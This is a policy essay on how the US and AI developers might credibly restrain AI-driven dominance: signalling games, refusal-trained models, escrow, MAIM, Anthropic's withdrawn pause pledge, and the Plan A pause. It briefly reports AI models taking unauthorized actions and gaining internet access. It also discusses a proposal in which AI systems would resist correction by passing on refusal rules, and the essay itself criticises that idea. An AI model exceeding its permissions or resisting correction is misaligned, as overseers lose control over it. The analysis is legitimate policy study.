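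Under the proposal, the United States could still build powerful AI and grow much richer and stronger than China. Patell and Guest treat a decision not to build superintelligence, or a deliberate balance of AI capabilities, as separate strategies. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a leader that guarantees the balance of power has to hold back or share a very large technological lead, while one that guarantees only other states' sovereignty could keep most of the benefits of AI.

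Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest. A war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even for a country likely to win it, and at times during the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Their proposals mostly concern the government, but private companies build the AI, and rivals may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, repeatedly linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, to the power of the American state.

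### Why an aggressive government would copy any costly gesture

Patell and Guest's appendices explore the power shift and type shift problems in a game adapted from Fearon and Powell:

1. The leader's government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which.
2. It spends an amount m on a gesture of reassurance.
3. The rival sees the gesture and decides whether to attack.
4. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample.

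Each side loses c in a war. An aggressive government gains V_D from trampling its rival, while a restrained one gains nothing. The trampled rival loses V_B, which is more than c. For illustration, let c be 20, V_D 50 and V_B 100.

A gesture can reveal the government's type only if a restrained government would make it and an aggressive one would not. Suppose the gesture prevents an attack but lowers the government's payoff by m. A restrained government that makes the gesture ends up with −m instead of −20, so it will accept an m of up to 20. An aggressive government ends up with 50 − m instead of −20, so it will accept an m of up to 70. In general the limits are c and c + V_D, so an aggressive government would copy any gesture a restrained one was willing to make. If m is between 20 and 70, the gesture would even suggest that the government is aggressive, since only an aggressive government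 would gain by making it.

The rival therefore learns nothing, and it attacks if it already put the chance of an aggressive government above c/V_B, which is 20% here. Spreading the cost over many years, like the upkeep of a foreign military base, makes no difference, because the leader pays whether or not it acts aggressively.

A penalty that falls only on a leader that tramples can work, because an aggressive government will hold back if the penalty is at least V_D, or 50 in the example. The rival still can't tell which type of government it faces, but it no longer needs to. The power shift makes such a penalty hard to find. If AI made domination worth 500, a penalty of 50 would not deter an aggressive government.

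To model the type shift, Patell and Guest give a restrained government a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival then waits only if p is no more than c/V_B. With the figures above, a 5% annual chance of such a change would break the arrangement within five years, because it compounds to about 23%. A penalty of V_D or more should still work after the change, since it restrains aggressive governments too. The arrangement is vulnerable to the type shift when the penalty is smaller than that, or when a later government wants domination more than expected.

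The game assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. A real rival may doubt that AI can provide one, that the United States will get it, and that Washington would use it to trample anyone. If the rival thinks each of these is 60% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of being trampled is about 22%, just above the point at which it attacks. If the last probability drops to 50%, the chance falls to 18%, and the rival waits. Patell and Guest therefore think that modest reassurance could be enough, even though none of their measures would satisfy a rival that was certain of all three.

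Some of the proposed measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. Such rules need careful wording. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an automated attack might meet neither condition.

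### Taking the choice away

Under a foreclosure guarantee, the United States would act now to make it difficult or impossible for the country to dominate its rivals later, whoever was in power. Patell and Guest describe two ways to do this with AI systems. Developers could keep dangerous capabilities out of the systems, leaving them unable to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or developers could leave the capabilities in place and train the systems to refuse such work, even if their own government requested it.

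Nobody yet knows how to steer AI systems as reliably as the proposal requires. Users have often got systems to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Building a system without a dangerous capability may be no easier than training it to refuse, because such capabilities can emerge as a by-product of general ability, and the developer would have to find and suppress them.

Verification is harder still. A rival would have to believe that the American systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help with trampling, and that there are no secret ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights needs few resources to undo its refusal training, so a single inspection would prove little. Governments would resist closer inspection because it would expose military and commercial secrets, Vaynman and Volpe explain in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*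 (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine the code and data closely to tell them apart.

Inventions with both peaceful and military uses create another gap. An AI system that refuses all weapons work might still discover a material or manufacturing method that makes a decisive weapon possible, and the government could then build the weapon without the AI. To close this gap, the guarantee would have to restrict a great deal of useful civilian research. Aarne and Petrie expect that, in the long term, a rival would need to monitor a country's entire research system to be sure nobody there was developing a way around the rival's own nuclear deterrent.

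A model that refuses to help with trampling might still help to train a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help to build the next only if the new one carried the same guarantee. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, mentions a similar rule, in which American AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build AI without that safeguard. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself so much, and finds it hard to imagine any other step the country could take beforehand that would still bind it once it had the advantage.

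A rule that passed itself on in this way would create dangers. It would require AI systems to resist one kind of correction, while many safety researchers want people to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles.

### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest also consider three devices that are more speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and find it far from obvious that it should.

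Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and keep using remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. The main flaw is that the deposit has to be worth more than the gains from domination, and any deposit that American voters would accept might be trivial to a country with that much power. The United States might also retake the chips by force, although it would then have to attack the host country and the rival it wanted to dominate at the same time.

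An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The idea comes from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Nuclear powers already fit some warheads with locks against unauthorised use, but those locks restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire. To reassure a rival, active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and the rival would need to know that nobody was building replacements without the restriction. The main flaw is that the weapon must correctly detect whether an attack has happened. The United States could feed it false evidence to unlock it for a first strike, and an enemy could conceal a real attack to keep it locked. A missile that switched off in a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, since it would only have to detect its own location, but it could not be used to retaliate against targets there.

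Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets if evidence showed that the United States had struck first. For example, a switch might cut power to the country's military data centres. The main flaw is that an enemy could forge the evidence and cripple the United States without a fight. A heavier penalty would reassure rivals more but also make a false alarm more dangerous.

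### What the United States could still do in an emergency

Restraint should be a better hedge than destroying models or data centres, because the United States would keep most of its AI. Patell and Guest do not work through what would happen if the follower cheated, a third country caught up or American leaders had misjudged the danger. The outcome in each case would depend on which measure the United States had adopted.

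| Measure | The follower cheats | A third country catches up | Leaders misjudged the danger, or a new one appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous capabilities out of AI systems | The US must restore them before it can answer in kind | The same | The US may lack skills it needs for defence |
| Train AI systems to refuse to help trample | The US can defend itself and keep developing AI, but cannot use AI to threaten the cheat's survival | The same, unless the rule protects only named states | Depends on whether later leaders can change the rule |
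| Keep chips in escrow abroad | The chips keep working unless the host sides with the follower | The chips keep working unless the host sides with that country | The US can use the chips but cannot quickly bring them home |
| Active shields | The US can answer an attack but not a secret build-up | The same, if the shields respond to any attacker | The shields block any strike that their designers did not foresee |
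| Automatic degradation | The US can answer an attack, but pays the penalty if it strikes first | The same, if the rule covers all states | A justified first strike still triggers the penalty |

Neither the shields nor the automatic penalty works well against a rival that cheats secretly. Suppose China agreed to limits on AI and then secretly began building superintelligence. It would have attacked nobody, so American shields would stay locked, and an American strike on its data centres with other weapons would trigger the penalty. The measures would still allow the United States to race to stay ahead. The two sides could agree on an exception for proven cheating, but China would then worry that Washington might invent a breach to invoke the exception.

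Training AI systems to refuse has a different weakness because the rebuild time may be short. If the government can retrain a model to comply within days, the United States is well protected in an emergency, but a rival would have very little time to notice the change and react. A guarantee that each generation of AI enforces on the next would reassure rivals much more because no government could quickly remove it, though it would also leave the United States no way to back out.

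A commitment that later governments cannot undo protects rivals from a change of intentions, but it also prevents those governments from correcting a mistake. A future president might discover that a hostile regime was about to release an engineered disease, and that American AI would not help to overthrow it. Patell and Guest face the same dilemma in comparing automatic degradation with the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Under that resolution, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring sanctions back automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar override would let the United States cancel a penalty triggered in error, but a dominant United States might also use it to avoid a deserved one.

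A time limit could soften the dilemma. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might recover its deposit a long time after reaching some agreed level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Model specifications could likewise be changeable only through a slow, public procedure. Either arrangement would give a later government a way out and rivals some warning, provided the government could not bypass the procedure.

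### Threatening sabotage instead

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. For example, an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a scheme Hendrycks had proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give its owner lasting dominance. The threats would escalate in steps, and fully automated AI research would be one of the activities most likely to provoke them.

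Under this scheme a rival relies on its own power to do damage, so nobody has to prove what an AI system would refuse to do. The leader still gives up some protection, because Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to defend their AI projects against sabotage in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. The United States would keep its data centres but leave them exposed, which would give China something close to a veto. The United States could remove that veto by building protected sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take significant time and effort.

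Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. The objection has some force because, although perfect trust may be out of reach, the arithmetic of the game shows that a slightly less fearful rival may decide not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger if one country is clearly about to pull far ahead, since Patell and Guest also find promises hardest to believe in that case.

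Deterrence also has problems. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious moment to strike, so each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might start a war by mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the current scheme does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. One worry is that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections.

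Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that threats of sabotage are not a reliable way for a leader to keep the peace or for a follower to stay safe.

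### If no such advantage is possible

Fearon doubts that AI will ever let one nuclear power safely overpower another. An attacker, he argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. The operation would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. For example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's country in advance.

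These defences take time to prepare. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States formally began building in 2020 and planned to finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up weapons research, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them. Fearon also questions the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by assumption nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

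If Fearon is right, the United States would give up very little by promising not to dominate nuclear rivals, because it could never have dominated them anyway. The rivals would not need the promise either, unless they mistakenly believed they were in danger. Mueller, who contributed to the same collection, thinks such beliefs matter more for stability than the facts do. He advises a country in the lead not to oversell AI's military potential. American leaders have done the opposite. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *AI and Grand Strategy* that the administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Toning down such claims would be far cheaper than active shields, and the United States would keep all its capabilities.

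### Mutual restraint without giving anything up

As an alternative to deterrence, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also use new capabilities with restraint. It would keep up with its rivals in AI, improve its intelligence about their progress and, above all, make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Because the United States would surrender no capability, it could respond if China cheated, a third country caught up or a new danger appeared.

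Mazarr acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The plan depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that neither country comes close to complete dominance. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that it will, and suggest that the use of AI coding agents to build new AI may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing acceleration. If they are right, mutual promises would come under strain when they were most needed.

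Mazarr would also protect American AI from attack by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of its infrastructure. A preventive strike would then be less likely to succeed, but China would also find it harder to see what the United States was building. Mueller sees this as a general conflict, since a country cannot be as safe as possible from attack and also vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

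## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised to stop building more powerful AI whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. While the promise was in force, Anthropic kept the means to break it, so outsiders had to guess whether the company would pause once pausing became expensive.

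### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels. These work like the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stronger precautions for models that could do more harm. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not yet take the precautions that the model's level required.

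Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. If a model set off a warning and the next level's precautions were not ready, training would stop. If the model had already passed into the next level, staff would lock down its weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, describes the pause as unilateral and as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

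The board could still change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic might also loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the idea that a dangerous model becomes acceptable because other companies' models are dangerous too.

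A year later Anthropic came close to accepting that idea. A footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The same version was stricter about deletion and said Anthropic would delete a model's weights if it could not secure them even with temporary measures. But a developer that keeps its data centres can probably retrain a deleted model in about three months, so even this was closer to a pause than to foreclosure.

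The promise therefore constrained Anthropic only weakly. The main penalty for breaking it was public embarrassment, and the board could avoid a formal breach by changing the policy first.

### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later the company replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to doing alone.

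Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, observe that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For instance, security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

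Instead of the pause, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It has met some of these goals, including one to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can speed up safety work, but missing them does not bar Anthropic from building its next model.

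### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors". It covers three situations:

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
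| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost or effort | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

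A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set out two ways to cross it. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress was twice as fast as expected without AI's help. In July the company narrowed the second test to exclude cases where AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic also made clear in April that it could still pause in other circumstances.

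Anthropic's commitment as a leader ends when it loses its lead. This keeps Anthropic from being bound by its promise while a rival overtakes it, but it also lets a follower release Anthropic from that promise by catching up. Neither side can easily check whether the conditions are met, because developers keep their best models private for a time. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear.

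The first condition soon became more than hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026, made ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but said this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Even so, Anthropic would have to delay as leader only if it had clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else would not soon have such a model.

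### The argument over the withdrawal

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it without regret. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause unilaterally, but a voluntary pause was never among his main aims for such policies. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and test practices that governments might later require. He credits the old policy with improving defences against misuse, but its next levels would have required protection against theft by the most capable states, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years.

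Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one developer would alert others to the danger. A developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous, and some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity. He adds that a party proposing a draw is more credible if it has a good chance of winning the race. That is an argument for a leader to keep its capability to bargain with, at least until others are ready to stop.

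Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also had a reason not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The same problem affects any pledge whose maker also runs the test. Heavier consequences for crossing the threshold make the pledge more believable if the test is honest, but they also make the maker less likely to run it honestly.

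Later events fit this account. In February, when crossing a threshold brought heavier duties, Anthropic decided that it had not crossed one. In November, under the softer policy, it declared that it had crossed a more demanding threshold. But nine months of progress could also explain the difference.

Williams and Freund compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. The first was to pause as promised and fall behind. The second was to keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk. The third was to drop the promise openly, which they think was best. They still see a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible warning, while a published report admitting high risk would attract less attention. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs.

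Critics reply that Anthropic's promise was never a commitment, because the company dropped it when it might have had to pause. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since early 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to one difficult test. But he argued for it because the next levels would have forced a long pause, which is very close to what the critics allege. The critics are right in Schelling's sense of commitment, since Anthropic could remove the obligation itself and was willing to accept the consequences.

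On 18 November 2026 the signatories of a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, they accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic did not restore the promise. Twelve days after the statement, its chief executive still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He did want to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

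### Pauses without a promise

By then, Anthropic had paused some of its work anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. They could return to their old work only once their teams had met certain security criteria.

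OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds through a central system. The company kept its model weights, chips and staff, so it could resume as soon as it was satisfied with the fixes.

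OpenAI could pause without losing much ground because the pause was short and easy to reverse. It lasted 11 days, about a twentieth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. OpenAI's American competitors were closer, but Anthropic had also just lost several weeks of training. OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released, and if a competitor had suddenly pulled ahead, it could have restarted within days.

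For the same reasons, rivals could learn little from the pause about OpenAI's longer-term intentions. It suggested that the company's managers would interrupt important work after a failure of containment, and that they knew how to do it. But a company determined to dominate its competitors would also want to keep control of its own models, so it might have paused too. A company willing to stop for 11 days to fix a fault might still refuse to give up a lead. Rivals also had no easy way to confirm that the pause had happened, because a data centre that switches from training to serving customers looks much the same from outside.

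Anthropic took further voluntary steps at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and might lengthen the wait. If such models arrived every three months, a two-week wait would add at most about 15% to each cycle. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic can reverse either step on its own.

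### What would have bound Anthropic

Anthropic could have written the pause into its corporate charter, which would have made withdrawal slower and more public. In Delaware, where the company is incorporated, changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote as well as a board decision, and the charter can require a larger majority than usual. But shareholders who stood to lose from a pause would have had a strong reason to vote to remove it, and rivals could not normally have sued to enforce it.

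The bigger drawback of an irreversible promise would have been locking in a badly chosen rule. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and repeatedly redefined the threshold for automated research. The first version required stronger protections for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded the abilities it had tested for did not justify those protections. A charter written in 2023 could have forced Anthropic to stop work over a danger it no longer believed in.

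A financial forfeit would have been closer to Schelling's enforceable bet. Anthropic could have deposited money with a third party, to be forfeited if it trained a model without the promised safeguards. To deter Anthropic, the deposit would have to exceed the gain from breaking the promise divided by the chance that an arbitrator would find a breach. If, for illustration, a pause would cost Anthropic $20 billion and an arbitrator would recognise a breach half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion. That is not much less than Epoch AI's estimate of the price of a gigawatt of AI servers.

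An arbitrator would also need something observable to rule on. The two November documents show how hard that would be to find, since the company had met its threshold as a forecast but not in any model it had released. Outside testers might help. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could make it harder to hide a result, but access alone doesn't let them stop a training run.

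The most binding arrangement would have given outsiders control of the chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so its contracts could have required suppliers to stop large training runs unless an independent body renewed its permission. This would have nearly eliminated Anthropic's ability to resume training on its own, if every supplier took part and Anthropic could not buy chips elsewhere. The suppliers would have needed a way to tell training from ordinary use, or a halt would also have cut off Anthropic's paying customers. Google, one of those suppliers, sells competing models and might welcome a long interruption, so it should not decide when training can resume.

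If a less careful developer then moved ahead, Anthropic could not respond without the key holder's consent. Anthropic gave this outcome as its reason for abandoning the promise. An automatic release when a competitor crossed the same threshold would protect it better, but the key holder would need reliable information about every competitor. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum level of spending on safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These would make Anthropic more accountable but would not force it to stop.

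### Promises made together

If all the leading developers paused together, none would gain on the others, which would remove much of Anthropic's objection. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to limit output could readily be challenged as one. A safety motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the defence that price competition would endanger public safety.

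*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September 2026 for slower gains in AI capabilities, and the leading companies signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

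The commitments in Anthropic's appendix carry less legal risk than a joint pledge, because a company that watches its competitors and decides alone how to respond has not made an agreement with them. They are also weaker, because no competitor owes anything in return. An exchange of promises backed by inspections and penalties would be far more convincing to each participant, but it would also look much more like the agreements that the law prohibits.

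Companies can avoid this difficulty by asking for legislation, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with speed limits on self-improving AI. Such a law would bind reluctant developers as well as willing ones, and no company could cancel it by revising its own policy. Restraining developers in China would also take an agreement between governments.

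## A US-China pause that depends on the ability to restart

One of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published a scenario in which AI progress gets out of control. Its *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

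Neither country has to destroy its chips or models, so each can respond if the other cheats. But each must also accept that its rival could restart at any time.

### How Plan A would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would also trace existing chips, partly through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that auditors from the other country could inspect. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take a year or two to develop.

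The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Missing 1.5% of the world's stock in late 2025 would have left the equivalent of about 225,000 H100s undiscovered, more than twice what xAI's Memphis site had in September 2024.

From the early 2030s, companies would train more capable models under a limit that both governments raised together. During the pause, they would use expert-level AI systems in sealed data centres to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

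Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. The agreement might collapse, as the US-Russian New START treaty did when Russia suspended it in 2023, three years before it expired. A country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might eventually use them to gain a decisive advantage, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model might need so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it. The plan is therefore to finish the safety work and restart while the agreement still holds.

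If one side cheated openly, the other could destroy its AI chips, but would lose its own too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators see no problem, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a deal. The critic doubts that either government would give a rival this much power over its economy. China might destroy everyone's chips for an unrelated reason, such as depending on them less than the United States did. Experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can show that missiles are in the air.

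A member of the Plan A team replied that inspections and mutual threats would still be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. The team member also conceded that the side that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side that is ahead. Alexander likewise expects China to see the agreement as an enforced tie in a race it is losing. The United States would give up its lead, but the ability to restart limits how much it risks.

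### How long a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could hold. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, stresses that the inputs are illustrative. Some come from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, and others, such as how much a government values control over AI, are not based on evidence. The model helps show how the parts of an agreement affect each other, but its dates are not forecasts.

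The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows and relies more on its own slower research, so closing the six-month gap takes 12 months.

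A simplified version of the model gives the catch-up time directly. Let G be the gap in capability, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. If a stays constant, the follower catches up with a halted leader after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

In the full model, *a* rises as the follower gets more compute and better AI to help with research, so a pause becomes more fragile with time. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months. Doubling compute less than doubles the speed of research, so at a given level of capability, research speed takes a year to double.

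A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore faces the same gap but begins with research that runs twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61, rather than halving, because diffusion is no faster than before. If it starts after two years, catching up takes 5.74 months. Each side's capacity for a breakout grows during the pause, but anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change because both are still frozen. In Powell's account of preventive war, by contrast, the danger comes from a shift in power that both sides can see coming.

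Stockpiled compute also makes the end of a pause more dangerous. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares it to dry tinder and warns that a badly managed pause could lead to a faster and riskier burst of progress afterwards. One respondent to the Plan A announcement would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's results give some support to restricting compute, because the period in which cooperation is possible shrinks from 18.9 months to 10.9 when compute doubles every three months instead of six.

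### When both sides would keep to a pause

Gan combines this catch-up model with a game in which each government chooses whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each government. Sole control of AI is worth another 4, and the two governments split that value equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

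| What a government gets from | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| An unanswered breakout, in which it advances while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| A race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both then get 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

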